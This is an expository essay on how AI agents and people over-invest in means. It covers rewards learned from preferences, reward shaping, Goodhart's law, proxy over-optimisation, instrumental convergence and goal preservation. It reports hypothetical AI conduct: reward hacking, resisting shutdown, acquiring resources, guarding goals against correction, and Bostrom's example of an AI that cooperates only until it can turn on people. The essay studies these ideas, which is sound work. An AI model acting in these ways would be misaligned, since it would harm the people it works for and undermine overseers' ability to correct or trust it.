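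Marklund and colleagues judge the agent by its average reward over an endless future, but an agent with a known deadline can still over-invest in the instrumental state. Suppose it enters that state with 1,000 steps left, and the proxy reward there is 1. It maximizes its proxy reward by staying for 999 steps and moving to the terminal state for the last one, when no time remains for the long wait that would normally follow. It reaches its goal once and ends with a true total of −899, whereas an agent that kept making round trips could expect to earn over 1,000. With only ten steps left, it would stay for nine and end with 91, so a short deadline limits the damage.

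### How people's choices teach the error

A system that learns its rewards from people's choices can end up rewarding an agent for standing still one step from its goal, a mistake few designers would make knowingly. Paul Christiano and colleagues described a common method for learning rewards this way in 2017. A person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and are more likely to choose the clip with the larger total. It then searches for the reward function that best explains the choices.

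People also care about where a clip ends, as Alice did when she chose vegetables for her health. Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 that a person judges a clip by adding the value of its final state to the rewards earned along the way. In the three-state example, the agent might move from the common state to the instrumental state in one clip and stay in the common state in another. Anyone who understands the situation prefers the first clip, because it ends one step from a reward of 100. The standard method cannot represent expected later reward, so it accounts for the preference by assigning about 97 points to the instrumental state itself.

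Next, someone compares staying in the instrumental state with moving on. In the model, people choose with some randomness and would move on about 88% of the time. From this the method estimates that the terminal state is about 2 points better. The resulting rewards for the three states are 0, 97 and 99. The people chose sensibly each time, but an agent trained on these rewards never leaves the instrumental state, because it collects 97 points there at every step.

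The second theorem of Marklund and colleagues gives conditions under which the conflation is complete. If people compare single steps from the same starting point, the comparisons connect all the states, and the data are unlimited, then the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant. By their third theorem, an agent trained on such data in the three-state example earns a true reward of −1 per step whenever M exceeds (1 + e + e²)/(1 − e²). With e at 0.01, that threshold is about 1.01, barely above the 1 that M must exceed for the trip to be worthwhile. With longer clips, the standard method recovers some blend of reward and value, which they expect to fail too.

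Their hypothetical application is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In *exposure therapy*, a therapist prompts the thoughts that trigger a compulsion, such as hand-washing, and asks the patient to resist it, perhaps for a minute at first and longer later. If the system learns its rewards from people's choices between transcripts of professional sessions, it may be rewarded each time a patient abstains briefly. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the system does best by asking for repeated short abstentions and never building up to longer ones. Its provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step that needs its own fix.

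Marklund and colleagues prove their first and third theorems only for the three-state example and leave a more general result to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The example does not depend on an exact mixture, since any proxy reward above 0.99 for the instrumental state has the same effect. It shows that a slight error can ruin an agent's performance in such an environment, but not how many real environments are like it.

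### Paying for progress without creating a loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned in their 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without achieving the real goal. But an agent rewarded only at its goal may wander for a long time before it receives any reward, so designers use *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for signs of progress. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can add such rewards without changing which policies are best.

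*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with the example of a bicycle on a short road. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each other step toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the rider gains 1 by going forward and back, and can repeat this indefinitely.

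The remedy is to take the bonus back when the rider retreats. The designer gives each position a *potential*, a number for how promising it is, and these rise from 0 to 3, 6 and 9 along the road. The extra reward for any move is the potential of the new position minus that of the old one. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now costs 4, so going forward and back loses 2, exactly as it did with no shaping. The same cancellation happens round any loop. If a rider goes from A to B to C and back to A, and Φ stands for the potential, the extra rewards are

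(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0.

The theorem concerns agents that discount future rewards. If each step's delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1, the extra reward for a move from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential. Over an endless future, the discounted extra rewards sum to minus the potential of the starting state, whatever the agent does, so they cannot favour one policy over another. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that individual moves round a loop may still earn positive extra reward. With γ at 0.9, an agent that stands still at a potential of −10 receives 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10, but it would receive the same total if it moved elsewhere.

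In the three-state example, using the value function as a potential does no harm, but using it as a reward leads to a very bad policy. Because the example uses average reward, the values in the table below are undiscounted, and the common state's value is set to 0.

| What the agent does | True reward | True reward plus change in value | Value used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
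| Leaves the common state | 0 | 97.06 | 0 |
| Stays in the instrumental state | −1 | −1 | 97.06 |
| Moves to the terminal state | −1 | 0.97 | 97.06 |
| Returns to the common state | 100 | 0.97 | 99.03 |
| Average per step, making round trips | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.92 |
| Average per step, staying in the instrumental state | −1 | −1 | 97.06 |

When value serves as a potential, the agent receives 97 points for reaching the instrumental state, receives nothing more for staying there, and loses all 97 by the end of the round trip. If value is instead the reward, the agent receives the 97 points again on every step it stays. Using value as a potential also makes the problem easier. In the instrumental state, the agent earns 0.97 at once by moving and loses 1 by staying, so it needs to look only one step ahead. Klassen therefore suggests that designers look for potentials that approximate the value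 function.

According to Bahrpeyma, Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of estimates, shaping with a potential is equivalent to using that potential as the learner's initial value estimates. Experience can therefore correct a badly chosen potential. If the learner is instead rewarded for the means itself, experience won't correct the value it places on the means, because that value is accurate under its reward function. People's instrumental goals are like initial estimates in that experience can correct them. The man put down his car keys when he learned that the supermarket had no chocolate, but he would have kept them if he had been rewarded for holding them.

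Bahrpeyma explains that in a task that ends, the guarantee holds only if the final potential does not depend on what the agent did, which designers usually ensure by setting it to zero in every final state. Otherwise an agent could end the task in a promising position and keep the bonus without reaching the goal, much as the student might if her university gave marks for being well prepared on the last day.

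Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, restates. For any extra reward that is not a difference of potentials, there is some environment and some true reward for which no policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it. However, Grant Forbes and colleagues, whose work Bahrpeyma reviews, showed in 2024 that a designer can still add many kinds of bonus in tasks with a fixed end, provided that each bonus is subtracted in full by then and the amounts subtracted do not depend on future bonuses.

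The theorem does not repair rewards learned from people's choices. Shaping adds to a true reward that the designer already has, whereas the standard learning method produces a substitute for one. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee is not even defined for a substitute unless something further links it to the original. A different substitute would be safe if it could be learned exactly from people's choices. Bradley Knox and colleagues observed in 2024 that an agent keeps its best policies if its reward is the *advantage* of each action, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. In the three-state example, the agent would then receive 0 for moving on and about −2 for staying. But Marklund and colleagues report that when the learned reward only approximated the advantage, the agents Knox's team trained did poorly in a set of tasks with fixed ends.

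### Which variant of Goodhart's law fits

The value function contains no mistake, because the instrumental state is worth 97 points more than the common state to an agent that will move on. It stops being worth that much only when the agent stays. But a proxy reward that overrates a means fails once an agent optimises it, so Goodhart's law seems to describe the problem. The four variants of the law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish help to locate the failure.

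*Regressional* Goodhart comes from random error in the measure. When the measure equals the goal plus random error, the option that scores highest will tend to have a large error in its favor. If the student compares many study methods, her errors in rating them vary as much as the methods' true effects, and both follow bell curves, she should expect the best-looking method to be only half as far above average as it appears. She can over-invest in a method by taking her estimate at face value, like the woodcutter who expected twice the true benefit from her whetstone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure.

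The harm from such noise depends on how often extreme errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on what happens as selection on a proxy becomes stricter. If very large values of the goal are more common than very large errors, selection stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, strict selection first becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error and the true quality of the selected options falls as the selection threshold rises.

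In *extremal* Goodhart, someone learns how a measure relates to a goal under ordinary conditions, then pushes the measure to a level where that relationship no longer holds. A student who has never spent more than an hour or two on her notes may assume that the fortieth hour will help as much as the first. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where a simple rule was always an approximation from cases where the underlying process changes, as the relation between height and wind speed does above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Sharpening an axe fits the second description once the edge cannot get any sharper. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI systems trained on a learned proxy. Strong optimisation pushes them toward outputs unlike those from which the proxy was learned, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

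*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure changes its connection to the goal. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen even to someone who understands the situation perfectly. Causal Goodhart is the closest match for an agent that lingers at a means. In every round trip, the instrumental state leads straight to the terminal state, so the two always appear together. The agent increases its time in the instrumental state by never taking the step that connected them. Similarly, the woodcutter makes her axe sharper by spending the hours when she could have used it to cut wood.

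The causal variant is not a perfect match. In Manheim and Garrabrant's examples of it, the goal influences the measure or the two share a cause, whereas a means helps to cause its end. They do consider a goal that depends on both the measure and a factor that the measure's user has overlooked, but they class the result as regressional or extremal if the user only selects among existing cases. An employer who hires the woodcutters with the sharpest axes is selecting, and will get some good woodcutters along with a few who do nothing but sharpen. A woodcutter who decides to sharpen for another hour is intervening, and she changes how much wood her sharp axe will cut.

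*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with different goals. In one form, a person in charge rewards others for raising a measure, and they raise it in a way that does nothing for the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story they treat as doubtful, in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Academics who publish to satisfy a promotion committee fit this pattern, but the student working alone does not. A designer who trains an agent on a flawed proxy arguably fits it too, since the agent then acts on the proxy while the designer still wants the goal. The means then fails for the designer because of this conflict of interest, even if the mechanism inside the agent's environment is causal.

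The remedy depends on which variant applies. Better estimates reduce regressional error, and caution outside familiar conditions limits the extremal kind. Neither would move the agent out of the instrumental state, because it has estimated everything correctly and staying is the best choice given its rewards. It would leave only if those rewards changed, for instance if it were rewarded for making progress rather than for being in a promising state.

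### The geometry of optimising too far

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why an agent's true performance can rise and then fall as it optimises a proxy. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces and corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

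An agent starts inside the shape and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises at first. Eventually the agent meets a face of the shape and can continue only by sliding along it, in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lead away from the true reward. The agent can change course several times as it meets more faces, and the true reward may start to fall at any of these changes.

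Marklund and colleagues draw a similar picture for their three-state example. The possible policies fill a long, flat triangle whose corners are staying in the common state, staying in the instrumental state and making round trips. With M at 100, e at 0.01 and a proxy reward of 1 for the instrumental state, the true and proxy rewards point only about one degree apart in the plane of the triangle. An optimiser that starts with random choices and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest first reaches the corner for round trips, where the true reward is 0.97 a step. It then moves along an edge to the corner for staying in the instrumental state. Along that edge, the proxy rises only from 0.990 to 1, while the true reward falls from 0.97 to −1.

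To measure how often such drops occur, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, including grids, branching trees and worlds with random rules. They paired randomly chosen true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them and increased the optimisation pressure in steps. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Drops were less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was smaller, and less severe when agents gave little weight to the future. The three-state example shows that a small angle does not guarantee safety, because in a flat enough shape even one degree can send the agent to the wrong corner. The environments and rewards were drawn at random, so the 19.3% does not estimate how often drops occur in the tasks people actually set.

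Their remedy is to stop early. If the designer can put an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the optimiser can stop when the proxy is rising too slowly, for the distance travelled, to rule out a loss of true reward. This prevented a drop in true reward in every experiment. In the three-state example the rule works perfectly, because the optimiser would stop at the corner for round trips with any assumed limit from one degree to thirty. In general, though, the rule loses some reward because it guards against the worst case. The average loss was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule also needs a sound limit on the angle, and a designer who underestimates the angle may do no better than one who never stops the optimiser.

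Designers are unlikely to avoid the problem by writing a better proxy. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that, whatever the environment and the true reward, no proxy is guaranteed to be safe from exploitation unless it is trivial. They also cite a 2020 finding by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that omits some of what matters can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. A proxy that rewards preparation but not the result is of this type.

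*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues more generally that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also offers a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Under a stated condition, even a little information about the true reward is enough for some proxy to improve on the present state of affairs, provided that the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. The result shows that such a proxy and level of constraint exist, but a designer would still have to find them, and would face the woodcutter's difficulty of knowing when to stop without seeing how much wood would be lost in the next hour.

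## Instrumental goals that crowd out final goals: the conceptual arguments

An agent can over-invest in a means because its horizon never ends or because its designer rewarded the means. Philosophers and AI researchers have made two more general claims. The first is that an agent with a fixed final goal will seek ever more resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. The second is that an agent can pursue a means for so long that it comes to want it for its own sake. Writers often treat these claims as one, since either kind of agent might accumulate money or computers. As with the student's tags, the two kinds behave differently once the means stops being useful, because only an agent that has come to value the means for its own sake will keep it.

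*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) mentions an animal that gives up a means. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently. It then has less need to process complex information and digests part of its own brain.

### More means to an unchanged goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argues that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, all just to play better chess. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless something explicitly counteracts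 them.

Bostrom turned this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*. Some means would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but most have good reason to, since not filing would interfere with their other aims.

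The thesis does not imply that every agent wants an unlimited amount of each means. An agent with access to reliable advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own. An agent that cannot easily acquire or use resources may do best to invest nothing in getting more.

Bostrom expects these limits to matter much less to an AI that is far more capable than people and has no rivals. Such an AI could build space probes that copy themselves, so one successful launch could gradually give it the resources of a large part of the universe. Even if it cared only about what happened on its home planet, it could use those resources to compute better ways of using that planet and to build ever stronger defences around it.

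Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, express part of the argument mathematically. They divide a universe into regions, and the agent can act in each one. Some actions require resources and others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. A *cheap lunch* is a course of action that may require some resources but returns them all and adds more, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

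Suppose the agent does not care what happens in a certain region, and its plans for the other regions leave enough resources free for a "cheap lunch" there, a series of actions that returns at least the resources it uses. Taking the cheap lunch cannot lower the agent's utility, because the agent gets back everything it used and can ignore any extra. If the extra resources allow a better action elsewhere, the agent has a reason to take the cheap lunch. An agent that is indifferent to the region where people live therefore has a reason to use that region for something else. It will trade with them only as long as trade brings it more than taking what they have.

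The model leaves out lost time, which mattered most to the woodcutter. Only the final state of the universe counts, so an agent loses nothing merely by gathering resources for longer. In this model, she could sharpen for as long as she liked and cut down the forest afterwards.

### An agent that is never quite certain

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that giving an agent a modest goal may not limit the resources it tries to acquire. He uses the term *infrastructure profusion* for an AI turning most of the resources within reach into infrastructure for some goal, to people's detriment. His 2012 article describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again.

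Suppose the agent scores 1 if 32 good paperclips exist and 0 if they do not. It has made them and is 99% sure of success. Each check uses one unit of resources and removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure. The first check raises the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. The second gains 0.0009, the third gains 0.00009, and the nth gains

0.009 × 10^(1 − n).

The cap on paperclips limits the agent's score to 1, but its expected score never quite reaches 1, so each additional check still raises it. If using resources carries no penalty and the agent has no other use for them, it will always prefer another check to stopping.

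If the agent loses 0.0001 for each unit of resources, it stops after two checks, because it would lose more than it gained from a third. Even if it lost only a trillionth per unit, it would stop after ten.

A small cost works well here only because the gains shrink so fast. Suppose the agent is instead building defences for its paperclips, and n units of defence reduce a 1% risk of losing them to 1%/(n + 1). At a cost of 0.0001 per unit, it stops after nine units, but at a trillionth per unit, it builds about 100,000. A designer who relies on a cost therefore needs to know how slowly the benefits decline. Bostrom also expects better technology to keep lowering the cost of acquiring resources.

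An agent can have reason to limit instrumental activity if its goal penalises strategies with very wide effects on the world, an exception that Bostrom allows. It can also have reason to do so if other goals need the same resources. For example, people rarely count the same 32 objects a hundred times, because they have other things to do. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, adds that agents with short horizons or goals that take few resources to fulfil have less reason to invest in infrastructure before working on the task itself.

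A deadline helps in a different way. If the paperclips must exist by midnight, checking the next morning cannot improve the result. Rewarding speed is not enough to prevent later checking. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, imagines an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and points out that hoarding resources would delay the milk. But after the delivery, nothing in that goal would prevent the agent from spending the rest of time confirming that it had brought the milk.

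Some participants in the reading group replied that a well-designed mind would *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. An agent content with 95% certainty would have no reason to check its paperclips, but it would also have no reason not to, unless using the resources had a downside for it.

Judged by its own goal, the paperclip agent never over-invests in checking, because no check lowers its chance of success and it has no better use for the resources a check uses. Its designers lose, however, because they wanted 32 paperclips and also wanted to keep everything else. Unlike Hutter's immortal worker, who never takes a holiday, the agent had already made its paperclips when it started checking. A goal can therefore keep generating instrumental activity even after the agent has achieved it.

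### How far the convergence goes

Gallow tested the convergence thesis by asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its final desires were drawn at random. He found biases toward choices that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's desires, and that leave it more options later. He found no such bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the results give at best weak support to the fear of catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (2026), summarizing his work, stresses that these biases are not guarantees.

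An agent with random preferences tends to keep its options open. Suppose it can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its preferences among the ten states are random, its favourite will be one of the nine in 90% of cases, and it will stay on to reach that state. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in a 2021 paper on power-seeking.

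*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues, among other challenges to Turner's argument, that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has. This matters for AI systems because developers do not choose the systems' goals at random. *The Veto Variable* avoids this problem by arguing from the agent's particular goal. If a task takes a week, switching the agent off after three days leaves part of it undone, whatever most other agents would want.

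*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that a means can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. A gardener who wants to grow a prize marrow could work overtime to pay for better fertiliser, but if she also wants quiet evenings, the extra money may not be worth it. Predicting whether she will work overtime requires knowing all her goals and how much each matters to her.

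*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) proposes that developers manage instrumental goals as structural features of AI systems rather than try to eliminate them as failures. That fits the woodcutter's case, since an agent with no instrumental goals would never sharpen the axe.

### How a means might become an end

John Stuart Mill argued in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people can come to want a means for its own sake. This was part of his case that people desire only happiness for its own sake. He accepted that many people do desire money, power, fame or virtue for their own sake. Money, he argued, is originally worth only what it will buy, but people associate it so closely with the satisfactions it brings that they may come to want to possess it more than to use it. This desire can keep growing while their desires for the things money buys weaken.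 Mill concluded that money has then become a part of their happiness.

The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that Mill, by treating money as part of a miser's happiness, blurred the distinction between means and ends that his own argument depended on. Moore asked how coins could be part of happiness if happiness is pleasure. The objection counts against Mill's proof that happiness is the only end, but it does not show that Mill was wrong to say misers come to want money for its own sake.

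The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave a different explanation in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). As societies develop, more steps come between a wish and its fulfilment. Nobody can keep the whole chain in mind and still do the next step well, so people work best when they concentrate on that step as if it were the goal. In his view, people lose sight of the end as a side effect of this efficient habit. The student would tag her notes slowly if she thought about her degree before every tag, but if she never thinks about it, she may keep tagging indefinitely.

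Money is Simmel's extreme case because it is a means to almost anything and has no particular use that would limit how much of it a person wants. He also observed that a miser runs less risk than a spender, because money kept in the chest cannot disappoint its owner the way a purchase can. Hannah Arendt extended the worry to people who judge everything by its usefulness. In a 1958 passage that Sylvan quotes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, she wrote that such people end up acting for the sake of "usefulness in general", which makes what they do meaningless.

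In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport applied the idea to motives of every kind and named it *functional autonomy*. Something a person first did to satisfy one motive can become a motive in its own right and outlast the original. A former sailor longs for the sea although he no longer earns his living there. A craftsman keeps doing careful work even when neither his income nor his reputation depends on it. Allport compared such motives to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer draws nourishment from it.

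The sailor is better evidence for Allport's theory than the miser, who may only be saving against misfortunes he cannot foresee. A retired sailor has no such obvious use for the sea. Still, he may have loved it from the start, or he may miss the company. Allport's theory names the persistence of some habits after they stop bringing rewards, but it also has to explain why these few persist when most fade.

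Evolution may also turn a means into an end. Eating helps an animal reproduce, and natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but the animal wants food, not descendants. No animal could learn from its own experience which foods help its lineage survive, because the evidence is spread over thousands of generations. Natural selection instead built the results of that long trial and error into desires such as hunger and a taste for sugar. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made a similar point in 1992 when they described organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness.

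When knowledge is stored as a desire, a change in beliefs does not change the desire. The man who wanted to give his sister penicillin would stop wanting to if he learned that it would kill her, but a man who learns that sugar is bad for him still wants sugar. The sugar example shows that a process that selects for results can produce agents that want the means to those results, although no agent's goal was displaced, because natural selection never had a goal of its own.

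Training an AI system also selects by results. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, discusses *intrinsification* in AI. If an agent often acquires a resource shortly before it receives a reward, it may come to value the resource for its own sake, as people do with money. A 2024 report on misalignment and catastrophe by Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett also considers AI systems that have instrumental goals as final ones.

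Such a system need never have had the right goal and lost it. Suppose that gathering resources helped with every task in training. A system that wanted resources for the sake of the task and a system that wanted them for themselves could then have behaved alike and received the same rewards, leaving developers unable to tell from its performance which one they had. These arguments make intrinsification plausible, but they give no estimate of how often it happens. (Later experiments have tested whether language-model agents keep pursuing an instrumental goal after its purpose has gone.)

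### Planners that keep their means conditional

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a planner whose means cannot displace its goals. The planner has a list of possible outcomes, a list of actions, a utility for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action. If a sick sister has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, the planner gives her the penicillin. New facts about the drug could change its choice but not its utilities. Because it assigns utility only to outcomes, it cannot come to value giving penicillin for its own sake.

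The essay uses this planner to argue that an agent which wanted only to spread its genes would still eat, because it would expect to leave no descendants otherwise. It would not also need to value eating for its own sake, as people sometimes mistakenly suppose when thinking about evolution. People likewise open car doors as a means to something else, and don't keep opening them when it serves no purpose.

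Yudkowsky grants that no one could build an efficient planner this way, because with ten options at each of ten steps it would have to compare ten billion plans. A practical planner therefore needs stored judgements, like the student's belief that tidy notes help, and relying on them is close to the habit that Simmel described in people. These judgements do no harm as long as the planner checks them against its final goal when circumstances change. The essay shows that an agent can in principle always value its means only for serving its final goal, but not that people do, or that a neural network will if nobody has designed it to keep instrumental and final value separate.

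### Whether a rational agent would guard its goal

An agent whose goals could change might still try to prevent the change. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to keep them from changing. It will freely drop and replace its instrumental goals as it learns more. If the student had foreseen that she would grow attached to her tags and fail the examination, she would have had a reason to avoid using the application.

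The dispute over this argument is about what instrumental rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows he can do it by pressing a button. If he intends to press it, his means fit his end, however terrible the end is. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, call this fit *means-rationality* and distinguish it from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that means-rationality never forbids an agent from abandoning its goal.

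In an example from Southan and colleagues, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She did not fail at her goal on Monday, because nobody offered her cake that day, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that she was never irrational about her means.

A critic replied by adapting another of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

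Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that an agent normally must not leave itself without the means it will need later, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when it fails to achieve it. The critic replied that the irrationality lies in neglecting a necessary means rather than in the later failure, so it does not matter what Marian wants on the second day.

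The critic seems to have the stronger argument. A woman who wants her children to inherit her house but dies without writing a will has no goals by the time the house goes to someone else, yet she neglected something while she was alive. Southan and colleagues could say that her case differs because she lacked a will rather than a goal. They would then have to explain why a goal is the only means an agent may discard.

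Other critics argued that the answer depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Suppose an agent would make 10 paperclips a day for ten days. At the end of the first day, it can swap its goal for one that the world satisfies automatically, worth 1,000 points a day. If it swaps, it will make no more paperclips.

| How the agent scores the ten days | Keeps its goal | Changes its goal | Choice |
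|---|---|---|---|
| Every day by its present goal | 100 | 10 | Keeps it |
| Each day by the goal it has on that day | 100 | 9,010 | Changes it |
| The first day only | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |

In a 2016 paper on agents that can modify themselves, Tom Everitt and colleagues concluded that an agent will protect its present goal if it judges the future by that goal. An agent that judges each day by whatever goal it has at the time would want to switch immediately to the easiest goal it can find, and few developers would want to build one. One critic wrote that attempts to formalise an agent that is simply indifferent to changes in its goals have so far failed.

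In an online discussion titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan's defence narrowed the disagreement. He accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that AI systems might guard their goals for other reasons, such as developers building them to evaluate the future by their present values. He maintained only that instrumental rationality by itself does not require agents to keep their goals. If he is right, the convergence thesis does not hold for every rational agent, but the prediction that agents will guard their goals still holds for any agent that maximises the expected achievement of its present goal.

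An agent with a strong reason to guard its goal can still lose it gradually, because it can protect the goal only against changes it can foresee and prevent. Southan and colleagues discuss agents that abandon a goal deliberately, whereas Mill's miser and Allport's sailor never decided to change what they wanted. An AI system may have no control over how training changes its goals.

### Changes for the better

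Mill thought it was sometimes good for a means to become an end. He believed that people first valued virtue because it led to pleasure and protected them from pain, but that they could come to love it for itself, as a miser loves money. He thought the love of money, power or fame often makes people harmful to others, whereas nothing makes them more useful to others than loving virtue for its own sake. He also valued this love because it makes people reliable. Others need to be able to count on their conduct, and cannot if they work out each time whether honesty is to their advantage.

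Someone can therefore achieve more of her original goal by coming to value a means to it for its own sake. Suppose a trader who wants only money could make ten deals worth 5 each, and could gain a further 20 by cheating on the last one. If her partners can see that she would cheat, they refuse to deal with her and she earns nothing, whereas she earns 50 if they can see that she values honesty for itself. Bostrom lists this kind of case as an exception to his claim that agents protect their final goals. An agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let others verify that it had, because they would not trust it otherwise.

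The student could also benefit from such a change. If she began to study thermodynamics only to pass and came to love the subject, she would probably pass more easily, because any extra hours she spent on it would still prepare her for the examination. Loving her tags doesn't help her in this way, since extra hours spent on them take time away from that preparation. A new final goal is safe for the old one when pursuing it for its own sake still serves the old one.

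Bostrom warns against relying on the good conduct of an AI that values such conduct only as a means. An AI whose final goal was to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people while that helped, then turn against them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them. A developer who wanted an AI to be honest even when honesty did not serve its other goals would need it to value honesty for its own sake, as Mill's virtuous person values virtue. But if the AI then guarded its final goals, as Bostrom expects, the developer would find it harder to correct any mistake in what it had learned to regard as honest.

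## Experiments with people

Mill, Simmel and Allport took their examples of misers and sailors from everyday life, where nobody can say how much saving would have been enough. Psychologists have since designed small tasks in which the means has a known use, so an experimenter can see when a participant gathers more of it than she needs, or lets it influence a choice it should not affect.

### Points that buy ice cream

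Hsee and his colleagues Fang Yu, Jiao Zhang and Yao Zhang gave one group of students a choice between two tasks. Six minutes of work earned a gallon of vanilla ice cream, and seven minutes earned a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters of the students chose vanilla, which is generally the more popular flavour and took less work. A second group had the same choice with points added. The short task earned 60 points and the long one 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 for pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task and got pistachio.

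The points could be used only to buy ice cream, so both groups chose between the same amounts of work and the same desserts. Hsieh (2013), in *Means versus Ends*, a dissertation on consumer choice, follows Hsee in calling this kind of difference the *medium maximisation effect*. The points seem to have changed the choice of at least a quarter of the students, some of whom presumably worked an extra minute for a flavour they liked less. Others may have inferred that pistachio was the better ice cream because it required more points, which would not be a fixation on the points themselves.

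Hsee and his colleagues attribute the effects of a medium to three illusions. The ice-cream experiment illustrates the *illusion of advantage*. Because 100 is larger than 60, the longer task seems to offer a better reward, even to a student who prefers what 60 points can buy.

The *illusion of certainty* makes a gamble look safe. Suppose one task earns 50 points, which can be exchanged for a mug, and another earns 100 points, which can be exchanged for a ticket in a prize draw. The points are guaranteed for both tasks, so the second can look like a larger sure gain, even though its prize depends on luck.

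The *illusion of linearity* hides diminishing returns, as the student's steadily rising count of notes can. Suppose every hour of work earns 100 points, and 100 points buy five films, 200 buy eight and 300 buy nine. A worker paid directly in films would see that the third hour adds only one film, but to a worker paid in points, that hour seems to earn as much as the first.

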